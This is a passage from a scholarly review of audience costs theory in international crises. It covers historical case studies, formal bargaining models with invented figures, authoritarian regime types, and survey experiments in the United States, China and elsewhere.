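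This is strong evidence against the claim that democracies have a general advantage when they make threats, but it bears less directly on audience costs. If Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco are right that penalties vary widely among democracies and autocracies alike, government type is a poor measure of the penalty, and comparing the two groups would show little even if audience costs mattered in every dispute. Gartzke and Lupu make a similar point. Fearon could be wrong in assuming that democratic audiences are stronger but right that audience costs make threats believable.

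Selection could also hide a democratic advantage. Suppose democracies' threats succeed 40 percent of the time on easy demands and 30 percent on hard ones, while autocracies' threats succeed 30 percent of the time on easy demands and 20 percent on hard ones. If democracies rely on their greater credibility to make only hard demands, and autocracies make only easy ones, both will succeed 30 percent of the time. The structural finding that leaders with larger audience costs start more disputes makes this possible, but it doesn't show that democracies chose harder demands in the cases Downes and Sechser studied. Until someone shows that they did, the simplest reading of Downes and Sechser's result is that democracy does little to help a coercer.

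Even a clear democratic advantage would not have proved the theory. Gartzke and Lupu note that whatever made a country democratic may also have made its threats more effective. In their study of crisis histories, Snyder and Borghard raise the possibility that democracies do better because their politics are easier for foreigners to follow, or because they analyse policy more carefully.

### Looking for the penalty in real crises

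Schultz had proposed that historians follow individual crises step by step to see whether the expectation of audience costs shaped what leaders did. Snyder and Borghard did this for crises since 1945 in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), looking most closely at Suez, the Iran hostage crisis, the war between China and India, and the Cuban missile crisis. They found hardly any audience costs and gave four reasons for this.

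Leaders seldom make the kind of threat that would expose them to audience costs. Snyder and Borghard cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied threats in twentieth-century crises and found none that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Almost all leaders who issued a clear ultimatum had already decided to fight. Others warned of "grave consequences" and left the time, place and method open. A leader in a crisis wants to find out how far his opponent will go, and if he commits himself before he knows, he may end up in a war that neither side wanted.

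Domestic audiences also care more about what a policy achieves than about whether it matches an earlier speech. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that preferred peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where they found audience costs, the public was already hawkish and had often pressed the leader to make the threat. Tomz, by contrast, had expected the costs to be larger when the public had reasons to stay out.

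Publics care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat. Snyder and Borghard cite Schelling's point about the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who refuses a public challenge to play has already lost. In the same way, a leader who ignores an encroachment may look weak even if he never promised to resist it, so making a threat adds little to what he loses by backing down.

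Finally, Snyder and Borghard found that authoritarian governments did not interpret democratic threats as the theory requires.

Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs*, examined about a dozen crises between great powers and also found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. The crises included Fashoda in 1898, when Britain and France nearly fought over the upper Nile, and Agadir in 1911, when the British minister David Lloyd George publicly warned Germany during a dispute over Morocco.

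The Cuban missile crisis shows why the penalty is hard to isolate even when the records are unusually full. In a meeting he secretly recorded on 16 October 1962, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that the United States did not care about missiles in Cuba. Because he had said he would not accept them, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. He treated his warning as a reason not to retreat, as Fearon's theory predicts, but he was talking about what Moscow might do next, not about voters. Republicans in Congress, including Senator Kenneth Keating, had been accusing him of tolerating a Soviet build-up in Cuba before he gave the warning. They would have attacked him for accepting the missiles even if he had never given the warning, and nobody can say how much worse breaking it would have made the attacks.

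### What silence in the records proves

Gartzke and Lupu doubt that historians could find audience costs in documents even if leaders feared them. A leader who plans to tie his hands has a reason not to write the plan down, because a public that learned about it would be less willing to punish him for backing down. He may also sense that retreat would be dangerous without putting the thought into words. Gartzke and Lupu add that neither Trachtenberg nor Snyder and Borghard examined a case in which leaders discussed the tactic and rejected it. They are ambivalent about the theory and concede that the difficulty of testing it gives critics a reason for doubt.

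In *The Empirical Evidence of Audience Costs Theory* (European Journal of International Relations, 2026), Tang applies Bayesian logic to the accumulated case evidence, asking how likely each piece would be if the theory were true and how likely if it were false. This approach is useful here because it reduces the argument about silence to a question about one number.

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that fear of audience costs influenced leaders in crises between great powers, then finds no mention of it in the records of twelve such crises. If leaders who felt this fear would leave a trace of it 30 percent of the time, the chance of finding no trace in all twelve records is about 1.4 percent, and the reader should now think the theory almost certainly wrong. If they would leave a trace only 5 percent of the time, that chance is 54 percent, and the reader's confidence in the theory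 should fall only to about 35 percent. Trachtenberg's conclusion requires a rate of something like 30 percent, while Gartzke and Lupu's objection requires something like 5 percent.

The higher figure seems closer to the truth where historians have verbatim records of long private meetings. Leaders who talk frankly about elections in such meetings have little reason to avoid mentioning audience costs. In 1971, for example, Henry Kissinger advised President Nixon on tape to delay the withdrawal from Vietnam so that any bad results would come too late to affect the 1972 election. Historians know a crisis like Fashoda from letters and dispatches, so the lack of any mention of audience costs there is much weaker evidence.

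### Where the findings agree and where they clash

Trager and Vavreck found that abandoning a specific threat carries higher audience costs than abandoning a vague one, which is consistent with Snyder and Borghard's finding that leaders prefer vague threats. Leaders who feared audience costs would prefer vague threats, but so would leaders who wanted to learn more about their opponent before committing themselves. Private messages could help to separate the two motives, because a leader who worries only about voters can be specific in secret, while one who wants to keep his options open will be vague there too.

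Experimental, statistical and historical studies have also found that audiences differ. Kertzer and Brutger found that the penalty depends on the leader's constituency, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found large differences between countries with similar institutions, and Snyder and Borghard found audience costs only where the public was hawkish. These findings don't support the idea that making a threat in a country with elections is enough to expose a leader to a large penalty for backing down.

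Researchers disagree mainly about how large audience costs are. Trager and Vavreck's respondents would have punished a leader more for some retreats than for losing a war, and Kurizaki and Whang estimated similarly large penalties, while Snyder and Borghard think the penalty for the broken threat itself is minor. Selection accounts for part of the disagreement, because leaders who expect to be punished for backing down tend to avoid empty threats. This explains why historians find few leaders who lost office after making one, and it may also explain why democracies' threats are no more successful than other states' in Downes and Sechser's data.

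Selection does not explain why leaders so rarely discuss the penalty for backing down in private. It works only because leaders expect to be punished, so the stronger the selection, the more often that expectation should affect their decisions. Nor does selection explain why authoritarian targets failed to notice that a democratic leader had tied his hands. If coercers were selecting, they would make public threats mainly when they thought the target would understand them, so targets should usually have noticed.

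Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* that many studies are consistent with audience costs, but that the evidence that these costs are usually large enough to commit a leader is thinner. Their model suggests that small audience costs can be dangerous. If the penalty for backing down is large, a defender who is unwilling to fight either makes no threat or becomes willing to carry it out, but if the penalty is small, he may bluff. Challengers therefore sometimes test defenders, some of whom are willing to fight. This makes war more likely than if defenders had shown their resolve by spending money in advance, for example on military exercises.

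Most of this evidence concerns a leader who abandons his own threat. Snyder and Borghard's argument about national honour applies more widely, because it implies that a public can punish weakness in a leader who never threatened anything. If they are right, the leader of a target state could be punished for giving in even if he had made no public commitments beforehand.

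## What the target of a threat loses by yielding in public

A government that gives in to a threat loses whatever the coercer demanded. Its leader may also face punishment at home, other states may conclude that the leader will give in again, and the country may feel humiliated. Fearon's term "audience costs" covers only part of the punishment at home.

### Four different losses

A target that yields loses the value of what it concedes. In the autumn of 1939 Stalin demanded that Finland give him a naval base at Hankö, a new border on the Karelian Isthmus, and several islands in the Gulf of Finland, because he wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack. Finland would have lost the use of that territory even if nobody had thought worse of its government for handing it over.

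A leader who yields after publicly vowing never to give way faces an audience cost at home, and a milder public stand may be enough to create one. In survey experiments in China, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (*Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, 2022) found that leaders who denounce a foreign provocation meet more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. Voters, colleagues or generals may also punish a leader for giving something away or looking weak, even if he has said nothing in public. That punishment is a cost of yielding but not an audience cost.

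A reputation for yielding hurts a state by inviting further demands. The coercer, or another government that was watching, expects the state to give up more next time. This loss is not an audience cost, because no domestic audience imposes it, and even a dictator with no rivals at home would suffer it. It often falls on a successor, so a leader who expects to leave office soon may give it little weight.

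Honour or status is harder to separate from reputation. A country that expected never to face another threat would have no use for a tough reputation, but its people could still resent having submitted. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, treat the two together and suggest that people may defend them out of calculation, because their culture prizes revenge, or because they feel humiliated. They think provocation may be the most important source of domestic audience costs. This widens the term, because a leader whose country has been attacked can face these costs without having threatened or promised anything.

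### A rule for when a target yields

The inequality introduced earlier compared the concession and the cost of yielding with the extra harm that a target should expect if it refuses. It left out the demands that yielding may invite. With those included, a target yields if

concession + cost of yielding + expected later losses < expected cost of refusing

Here the cost of yielding covers punishment at home and injured honour or status. Later losses need a separate term because a leader may be able to hide a concession from his public but not from the coercer who receives it.

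Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader values the concession at 20, would lose another 30 by being seen to yield, and expects to lose 40 by refusing. He expects no later losses. Yielding in public would lose him 50, so he refuses, even though he values the concession at only half of what he expects to lose by refusing. If he can hide the concession completely, he loses only 20, so he yields. Now suppose he expects the coercer to return with new demands that will lose him another 25. Yielding in secret would then lose him 45, so he refuses even if nobody at home will ever find out.

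The coercer can also offer the target private compensation. If the leader values it at 15, his loss from a hidden concession falls from 45 to 30, and he yields. The table shows where the same compensation is enough to make him yield and where it isn't.

| Invented case | Total cost of yielding to the demand | Cost of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public concession, no later losses | 20 + 30 = 50 | 40 | Refuses |
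| Hidden concession, no later losses | 20 | 40 | Yields |
| Hidden concession, later losses of 25 | 20 + 25 = 45 | 40 | Refuses |
| Hidden concession, later losses of 25, compensation of 15 | 45 − 15 = 30 | 40 | Yields |
| Public concession, no later losses, compensation of 15 | 50 − 15 = 35 | 40 | Yields |
| Public concession, later losses of 25, compensation of 15 | 75 − 15 = 60 | 40 | Refuses |

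Without compensation, secrecy changes the leader's decision only when the concession and the later losses total between 10 and 40. Below 10 he would yield even in public, and above 40 he would refuse even in secret. A coercer therefore gains nothing by offering secrecy when it demands something the target regards as vital.

The losses are not fully independent, although the rule treats them as if they were. A leader's opponents at home can attack him because the concession will invite more demands. Compensation may also reduce the later losses, since a coercer that had to compensate the target has learned that its threat alone was not enough. But a leader can't show his public a benefit that must stay private, so he may value it at less than it is worth to his country.

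### Why very strong coercers fail

States usually aim compellent threats at much weaker opponents, and the threats often fail. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, attributes these failures to the later losses a target suffers when yielding damages its reputation. To avoid those losses, a target may refuse a demand it would otherwise accept. A coercer that understands this can compensate the target with a side payment or ask for less, and even a target that cares about its reputation will then yield. Sechser argues that military strength makes a coercer more likely to underestimate the target's losses and offer too little.

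Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* sets out a related model in which a coercer makes a demand, the target accepts or fights, and a second dispute may follow. The coercer does not know whether the target is tough or weak. A tough target would suffer less from war.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the two sides dispute something worth 100 and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war. War would cost the coercer 10, a tough target 10 and a weak target 20. A weak target can expect 50 minus 20, or 30, from fighting, so it would give up as much as 70 to avoid a war. A tough target can expect 40, so it would give up at most 60.

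If the two sides will never meet again, the coercer does best to demand 70 when it thinks the chance of a tough target is below one third, and the safer 60 otherwise. A weak target's choice changes if there is an even chance of a second dispute over something of the same value. If it gives up 70, it keeps 30 and reveals that it is weak, so the coercer will demand 70 again. Its expected total is 30 plus half of 30, or 45. If it fights, it can expect 30 from the war, but the coercer then takes it for a tough target and will demand only 60 next time. That raises its expected total to 30 plus half of 40, or 50, so it fights over a demand that it would have accepted in a single dispute.

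A coercer that takes the target's reputation into account lowers its first demand from 70 to 65, and a weak target accepts. The difference of 5 is the value the target places on its reputation. A coercer that overlooks this value demands 70, and both kinds of target refuse. *Goliath's Curse* attributes this mistake to strong coercers.

In the later model, strong coercers can fail without making any mistake. Suppose the coercer grows stronger, so that its chance of winning rises to 60 percent, its cost of war falls to 5, and the cost of war is now 15 for a tough target and 30 for a weak one. The larger demand is then worth the risk to the coercer if the chance that the target is tough is below 43 percent, up from 33 percent. If the coercer's initial estimate of that chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, its first threat fails about 9 percent of the time, up from about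 6 percent. The coercer accepts this higher risk because it still expects to gain more overall. Better information about the target's fears would help a coercer that had misjudged them, but one that had knowingly risked a large demand might do so again.

### Whether yielding invites more demands

Sechser's argument requires targets to believe that giving in will bring further demands, but his model includes a case in which it would not. If the coercer demands only 60, tough and weak targets both accept, so the coercer cannot tell from acceptance which type it faces. He suggests this may explain why several scholars found that states that gave in seldom acquired a reputation for weakness. A modest demand can therefore spare the target a loss of reputation as well as reduce what it concedes.

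Fear of losing a reputation for resolve by yielding seems reasonable when a demand is large enough to separate tough targets from weak ones. According to *Dovish Reputation Theory*, backing down damages that reputation if all else is equal, but fighting and then showing signs of war-weariness can damage it just as badly. The paper's evidence comes from survey experiments with the general public and British members of parliament, statistics on disputes, and case studies of the First World War and the first Iraq War. Treisman (2004) defends some appeasement because a state without the resources to fight every challenger may be better able to deter the rest if it concedes to one.

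A second difficulty is that targets may refuse for a simpler reason. Cebul and colleagues think that a target often rejects a demand because it expects the coercer to make intolerable demands whatever it does, so it keeps the disputed thing for as long as it can. In the rule, Sechser's target refuses because yielding would add to its later losses, whereas this target refuses because yielding wouldn't spare it much, which lowers the right-hand side. The coercer sees the same refusal in both cases, but a side payment that makes up for a lost reputation does little for a target that expects an attack regardless and needs an assurance it can believe.

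These reasons are hard to separate in the historical data. In a 2016 study, Sechser found that targets resisted more often when the coercer was nearby, had been aggressive towards them before, or could project power over a distance. All three make later demands more likely. But as Cebul and colleagues point out, he acknowledged that his data could not prove that fear of those demands caused the resistance.

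Cebul and colleagues tested the role of strength more directly by asking Americans how the United States should respond to a demand from China. Some respondents read about a more powerful China and some about a China with a record of restraint after others had complied. Greater power made China's threats more believable and its assurances less so. On balance it helped the coercer, lowering respondents' resolve by about 0.18 points on the study's scale, but a record of restraint lowered it more, by about 0.29. This counts against any simple claim that power backfires. But the experiment didn't test whether strong coercers misjudge their targets, and Americans reading about China are not in the position of a small state facing a much stronger one.

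Finland is Sechser's main illustration. Stalin's negotiators pointed to a map and repeatedly asked whether the Finns would "perhaps give up this island". The Finns saw that the negotiators were looking for their breaking point, and refused. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland finally ceded more land than Stalin had first demanded. In *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, Sechser (2022) compares this with Ukraine, where Russian threats also failed before a costly invasion. Neither case shows whether the weaker state refused because it wanted to protect its reputation or because it expected the coercer to make more demands.

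### How the public reacts to coercion

*Coercion and Provocation* describes experiments that tested whether threats and violence can make a target's public more willing to resist, even though resisting then carries worse consequences. Dafoe and colleagues gave an online sample of Americans different accounts of a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. Among those who read about an attack on the American forces, 64 percent were willing to use military force to back their country's claims, compared with 40 percent of the control group. Reading about the attack also increased the economic losses, military casualties and risk of war that respondents would accept.

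Respondents may also have become tougher because the attack made them think China more hostile. To rule this out, Dafoe and colleagues wrote two more versions in which planes flew dangerously close to each other. In one they narrowly missed, and in the other they collided and the American pilot died. The two groups had similar beliefs about China's intentions and capabilities, but those who read about the collision still preferred a stronger response. Other respondents read that a pilot had died when his plane crashed in a storm on a routine patrol over the same sea. They were no more resolved than the control group, so a death in the service of the policy increased resolve only when it happened in a confrontation.

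Respondents in the attack and collision groups gave much more weight to punishing China and honouring the pilot as reasons for their views. The evidence that they cared more about their country's reputation was only suggestive. If these answers are a good guide, the experiment bears more on honour than on the fear of later demands that is central to Sechser's argument. It also measures support for resisting, not willingness to punish a leader who gives in. But a leader will probably find a concession harder to defend when public support for using force has risen from 40 to 64 percent.

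These experiments involved an attack or a death. In a 2022 survey, reported in the Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, the political scientist Andrew Chubb studied what happens when a coercer only makes its pressure public. He asked people in 11 countries to imagine a crisis with China that followed an accidental collision at sea or, in India and Kazakhstan, a clash on the land border. At first both governments kept the crisis secret, and China privately threatened force and economic punishment. Respondents then learned that China had revealed the standoff, along with news of either a threatening official statement, a wave of online calls for war, or mass street protests in China.

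More than 35 percent of respondents changed their minds about what their own government should do, and more of them moved towards confrontation than towards avoiding it. Australians became more likely to support a strong military response, while Vietnamese support for military confrontation fell. There was limited evidence that publicity deterred people in the Philippines, Japan, India and New Zealand. Chubb had no control group that answered the questions twice without any news from China, so some respondents may have changed their answers because they had a second chance to think about the crisis.

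Specialists reacted similarly. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* (Chubb 2024) reports a survey of 799 international affairs experts in nine countries. After China went public, they thought it more likely to use force and less likely to back down. They also became more inclined to approve a military response and to stand firm against economic punishment. Publicity therefore made both China's threat more believable and compliance less attractive. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb 2026) reports that, in the 2022 data, people who disliked China tended to think it more resolved. The people most convinced by such a threat may therefore be those least willing to compromise.

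Some targets of public pressure have yielded and others have resisted. In 2012, during a standoff with the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, Chinese official rhetoric prompted many online calls for war. Manila soon returned to negotiations, and Beijing ended up in control of the shoal. In 2016 China encouraged boycotts of South Korean goods to stop the deployment of an American missile defence system. According to the Asia Society report, this almost certainly strengthened Seoul's commitment in the short term, although it may have discouraged similar decisions later. Both cases fit the rule that public pressure can make both refusing and yielding more damaging to the target, and that the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

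Unlike the American experiments and Chubb's surveys, a draft study in Taiwan asked people to judge a particular surrender, that of Kinmen (called Quemoy earlier in this report). It found a backlash whatever the justification. If later work confirms this, leaders can't rely on a good explanation to prevent a backlash. The result may apply only to inhabited territory, though, because everyone can see who governs an island, while limits on a weapons programme leave more room for argument about who gave way. A backlash doesn't mean that the public is united, either. *Stand up like a Taiwanese*, which uses national surveys from 2016, 2019 and 2020, finds that the public considers responses to Chinese pressure ranging from siding with China to allying with the United States and Japan against it.

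### Publics that prefer peace

If Snyder and Borghard are right that publics who prefer peace forgive empty threats, a target's leader who avoids a war by giving in might even expect the public's thanks.

Some of the experimental evidence supports this. Across the whole sample, Dafoe and colleagues' respondents rated avoiding a conflict that could kill Americans, Chinese and others as the most important reason, and more than a third of those who read about the attack were still unwilling to use force. Nguyen Cao describes an experiment that tested whether signals of American support would make the public more belligerent in Japan, an American ally with a territorial dispute with China. The signals made American intervention seem more credible, but they didn't raise support for escalation or encourage people to punish leaders who announced aggressive policies and then backed down. Some leaders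 may even gain at home by yielding. If the leader in the worked example gained 10 at home for keeping the peace, he would lose only 10 in total by yielding, and he would have no reason to hide it.

But the objection is strongest against audience costs, because someone who doesn't care whether a leader keeps his word can still object to losing an island or taking orders from a foreign government. The preference for peace can also weaken during the crisis. Dafoe and colleagues found that the attack and the collision made people give less weight to the risk of war, so a poll taken before a confrontation may overstate how readily the public will forgive a concession at the end of it.

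A concession also becomes harder for a leader to defend once the threat has passed. While the threat is in force, people can compare the concession with the war they fear. Afterward, they can see what he gave up but not the war he avoided, and his critics can claim that war would never have come. Polyansky drew up his charges against Khrushchev two years after the Cuban crisis, when the immediate danger of nuclear war had passed.

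## Authoritarian leaders and the groups that can punish them

Fearon expected democracies to have larger audience costs because voters can remove a leader at little risk to themselves. Many scholars later assumed that autocrats can retreat almost freely, since nobody at home can safely punish them. If so, an authoritarian leader facing coercion would also lose little by yielding openly, and hiding a concession would matter mainly to elected leaders.

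In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks replied that most autocrats do depend on people who can remove them, usually a small group inside the government. She argued that a leader can face audience costs wherever domestic groups can coordinate against him, dislike a leader who threatens and then retreats, and are visible enough that foreign governments know he is vulnerable.

### How colleagues coordinate against a leader

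A minister who wants to remove a dictator needs others to act with him. Weeks compares the minister's position to the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, so a hunter who doubts his partner does better hunting rabbits alone.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a minister gains 10 if he and a colleague oust the leader together and keeps 4 if he does nothing. If he acts and the colleague does not, the leader's secret police arrest him and he loses 50. He will act only if he thinks his colleague is more than 90 percent likely to join him. If the leader could only demote him, at a loss of 2, a chance above 50 percent would be enough. A leader who controls the police is therefore harder to oust. The colleagues who removed Khrushchev in 1964 had first secured the cooperation of the KGB, which he did not personally control.

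Now suppose the minister owes his career to the leader and would probably fall with him, so a successful coup is worth only 3 to him. Doing nothing is worth 4, so he will never act, however sure he is of his colleague. Saddam Hussein and Kim Il Sung of North Korea filled high offices with relatives and loyal associates. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia picked many of his trusted ministers from obscurity, and they had everything to lose if he fell.

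### Why insiders would object, and what foreigners can see

Weeks thinks that insiders would punish a bluff for the same reasons as voters, because it damages the country's credibility and makes the leader look incompetent. She sees no theoretical reason why a junta or a party committee would care less about either than voters do. A new leader might restore the country's credibility, so even an official who privately welcomed the retreat could gain from replacing the leader who backed down. This account of insiders' motives is the least tested part of her argument, because researchers can rarely ask insiders what they think.

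Foreign governments need to know only that insiders could punish the leader, not what the insiders want. British newspapers reported Khrushchev's political troubles before and after the Cuban missile crisis. When Kim Il Sung purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, foreigners could see that nobody could hold him to account. In a new democracy, or a dictatorship that has just changed hands, outsiders cannot tell whether the official rules for removing a leader will work.

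When a leader is the target of a threat, his colleagues can punish him for yielding whether or not the coercer knows they exist. If the coercer does not know about them, it may mistake his refusal for stubbornness and not think to offer him a way to protect himself from them.

### Which authoritarian governments meet the conditions

Weeks applied these conditions to types of government, relying mainly on a classification by the political scientist Barbara Geddes. In a single-party state, the party controls most access to office. In a military regime, senior officers have some regular influence over policy and appointments. A personalist leader controls the security services himself and decides who holds high office. Weeks also separated dynastic monarchies, in which the royal family governs as a group, from those in which the king rules alone, as the Shah of Iran did.

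She then tested the argument on 1,582 militarized disputes from 1946 to 1999, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. She recorded whether the target made any military response, because a target should be less inclined to resist if it thinks retreating would be too damaging for its challenger.

| Government making the threat | Who could punish its leader | Estimated chance that the target resists |
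|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | Voters and rival parties | 27% |
| Single-party state | Senior party officials | 27% |
| Dynastic monarchy | The ruling family | 27% |
| Military regime | Fellow officers | 37% |
| New democracy | Voters, though foreigners cannot yet rely on it | 44% |
| Personalist regime | Nobody who can safely coordinate | 48% |

When Weeks grouped all autocracies together, democracies met less resistance than autocracies. When she separated autocracies by type, the democratic advantage over most types disappeared. The gap between military regimes and democracies was within the margin of error, while targets were about 1.8 times as likely to resist a personalist regime as a democracy. Monarchs who ruled alone also met more resistance than democracies, but that difference was not reliable. These estimates account for relative power, distance, alliances and the issue in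 dispute.

The pattern fits Weeks's argument, although it does not show that fear of punishment produced it. Personalist leaders often weaken their armies to prevent coups, so their targets may have resisted because they expected to win. Weeks answers that relative military strength did not predict resistance among the other regimes, but standard measures of strength may miss how badly a weakened army would fight. Downes and Sechser's objection to such data also implies that a target that made no military response may have ignored the threat rather than conceded.

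Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's large estimates of audience costs for Belarus and Turkmenistan are harder to explain by the threat of punishment from colleagues, since one man dominated each government. Their broader measure may reflect other dangers, though. A personalist leader may also fear an unlikely but severe punishment more than an elected leader fears a milder, more likely one. For example, if backing down gives a prime minister a 40 percent chance of losing an office he values at 20, he expects to lose 8. If it gives a dictator a 5 percent chance of dying in a coup, and he values his life at 200, he expects to lose 10.

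### Asking Chinese citizens

Weeks's test infers audience costs from the behaviour of targets. Surveys can be used to test for them directly, at least among the public. In 2014 Li and Chen presented Tomz's hypothetical invasion to 3,261 Chinese adults in two waves, with the Chinese government in place of the American president. Disapproval was 12 percentage points higher when the government made a verbal threat and backed down than when it stayed out, compared with 16 points in Tomz's American survey. The Chinese figure was about 6 points in the first wave, too small to distinguish from zero in that sample, and 14 in the second.

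Escalation affected the penalty differently in China. In Tomz's survey, the penalty reached 32 points when a president used force, took casualties and then withdrew. In China, it fell to about 7 points when the government displayed or used force without casualties, and returned to 13 when Chinese soldiers died. Li and Chen suggest that the public rewarded the government for showing its strength. If so, a Chinese leader could make a retreat easier to defend by sending ships first, which would make the crisis more dangerous.

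Li and Chen worried that intervening in a distant war was an American idea, so in May 2015 they gave another 2,114 people a story about a United Nations peacekeeping mission, bringing the total to 5,375 respondents across three waves. Disapproval rose by about 7 points when the government promised troops and sent none, and by about 10 when it sent them but withdrew them midway. Disapproval did not rise when the government kept its promise. Of the 256 people who gave a usable explanation for their disapproval, 62 percent mentioned China's international reputation or credibility.

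The wording of a threat matters in China, as it does in the United States. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, studied China's territorial and maritime disputes with two experiments, one on a hypothetical crisis and one that selectively reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. They also thought better of restraint when the government linked it to future success.

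A target's leader might therefore be able to denounce a coercer loudly while complying, provided he vows nothing specific. But experiments by Dafoe, Liu and colleagues on denouncing a provocation suggest that bluster may help a leader at the time but hurt him later. He cannot be sure which effect will be larger.

*Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, which Han and Fu presented in 2025, examines both failed threats and the opposite inconsistency, in which a leader promises restraint and then escalates. Its experiment has eight conditions, which vary what the Chinese government first commits to in a territorial dispute, what it does next and how it explains the change. The government explains a failed threat by saying that China is putting broader interests first or avoiding a strategic trap. It explains a broken promise of restraint by saying that foreigners have become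 entangled in the dispute or have betrayed China's trust.

In their abstract, Han and Fu expected disapproval in both cases but did not report the size of either effect. The question matters for assurance because a foreign state can more easily believe a promise of restraint if citizens would punish their government for breaking it. The promise gives little assurance if a claim of betrayal is enough to excuse the government, because a government can nearly always find a betrayal to complain about.

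### What approval means under censorship

People who live under censorship may hide their disapproval from a survey. In Li and Chen's first two waves, about 41 percent of respondents disapproved of the imaginary government's actions and 33 percent approved. Many people were therefore willing to criticise it, though others may have kept quiet. Weiss and Dafoe examined whether self-censorship had weakened the effects they measured.

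Self-censorship would usually make the penalty look smaller than it is. Suppose 30 percent of people disapprove of a government that stays out, 50 percent disapprove of one that bluffs, and a quarter of those who disapprove hide it. The survey would then record 22.5 and 37.5 percent, a gap of 15 points instead of 20. People could also be more afraid to admit disapproval after an embarrassing retreat, which would shrink the gap further.

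But the fear that leads people to hide their opinion from a researcher also makes them less likely to act on it. When Li and Chen asked 2,063 people what they would do if they were dissatisfied with the government's foreign policy, 40 percent said they would do nothing and another 15 percent said the government was doing fine. About 17 percent would complain on social media, 11 percent would complain to the government, and 2 percent would protest. The rest would talk to their friends.

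Li and Chen hope that party members with university degrees can stand in for the people who choose China's leaders, a group that one scholar put at fewer than five hundred. Half of these graduate members said they would express their dissatisfaction somehow, even if only to friends, compared with 40 percent of people with neither a degree nor party membership. Party members as a whole punished a retreat by about 6 points, compared with about 11 for other people. Ordinary members are so far from the leadership that neither result is much evidence of how the five hundred would react.

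Smetana (2025), in *Microfoundations of domestic audience costs in nondemocratic regimes*, found that Russians also disapproved of empty threats, but that the effect was much stronger among opponents of the leadership than among its supporters. Opponents in a personalist regime are the least able to remove the leader, and they already disapprove of him, so an empty threat would do him little further harm.

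### What a regime can hide, and from whom

A government that controls the news can affect whether the public hears of a confrontation. In 2017 Indian troops blocked a Chinese road-building project on land that China and Bhutan both claim. According to the Asia Society report, China issued more than 20 official statements during the 72-day standoff, and its media warned that the public's patience was running short. In 2020, after deadly clashes on the border with India, China tried to minimize public knowledge of the crisis. Keeping the crisis quiet left China's leaders more room to settle it.

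Authoritarian leaders can also describe the same dispute differently to different audiences. Research described in the University of Bergen's *How China tailors its messages on maritime disputes* found that state media tell Chinese citizens one story and foreigners another. Ramadhani (2019) notes in *Is Assertiveness Paying the Bill?* that China has tried to reduce tension in the South China Sea even though its public prefers tougher action. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston tested which explanations might make such restraint acceptable.

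Propaganda can make a later concession harder too. *Selling War at Home and Abroad* (2026) compares Russian coverage of the war in Ukraine for domestic readers with the coverage on RT, which is aimed at foreign audiences. The domestic coverage emphasized the enemy's threat and the high stakes more, and the risks less. Such messaging helps a government keep support for a war, but a public that has heard for years that the country's survival depends on victory will find it harder to accept a compromise.

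Controlling information does not work on the people who can remove the leader. Weeks points out that a leader could hardly hide a threat and a retreat from regime insiders, even without free news media. Generals, for example, would know whether their missiles had been withdrawn. Controlling information therefore reduces only part of the audience costs of yielding, and how much it helps depends on who would punish the leader.

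The leader in the earlier example values a concession at 20, would lose 30 by being seen to yield, and expects to lose 40 by refusing. If 20 of the 30 would come from the public and 10 from his colleagues, hiding the concession from the public reduces his loss from yielding from 50 to 30, and he yields. If only 5 would come from the public and 25 from his colleagues, hiding it reduces that loss only to 45, and he refuses.

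A leader can reduce the risk of punishment by colleagues by making them share responsibility for decisions. Troitskiy (2026), in *Offsetting Audience Costs*, argues that the Kremlin bargained with insiders before and during the invasion of Ukraine to limit defections and settle who would answer for risky decisions. This partly offset the penalty that Russia's leaders would face if the war went badly. Sharing decisions could also protect a leader who yields, since colleagues who approved a concession cannot easily condemn it. It did not prevent Khrushchev's removal, although he told his accusers that they had made the decisions together.

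A leader can also tell his colleagues what he must hide from the public, including what he received in return. Secret compensation may therefore be worth more to an autocrat who answers to a committee than to an elected leader who answers to voters.

### Whether foreigners believe that an autocrat is constrained

A target often tells a coercer that its people would never accept the demand. This claim is easy to doubt when the target's government censors the press, because such a government seems able to change its people's minds or keep them from finding out that it gave in.

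Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that a regime can make the claim more believable by allowing nationalist protests, which may turn against the government and are damaging to repress. Allowing them shows that leaders are willing to risk instability, and it makes a concession more dangerous for those leaders. Leaders who stifle protests keep the option of compromise open.

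Chubb's survey in 11 countries suggests that foreigners read such signals very differently. After China made the imaginary crisis public, 43 percent of respondents thought China was more resolved and 39 percent thought it was less so. Many took an official threat as a bluff. Street protests generally persuaded people that China would not back down, as Weiss's argument implies, but Australians, New Zealanders and South Koreans seemed to think that protests released anger and so made war less likely. Vietnamese respondents discounted nationalism on the Chinese internet, and the Asia Society report suggests that life under their own party-state may have taught them how a government manages online opinion.

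Foreign governments may concede too much to a regime because they believe its complaints about public anger that it stirred up itself. They may also mistakenly assume that a dictator who controls the news can yield safely, overlooking the colleagues who would use the concession against him. A coercer who assumes this will see no reason to help him save face.

### How authoritarian targets read democratic threats

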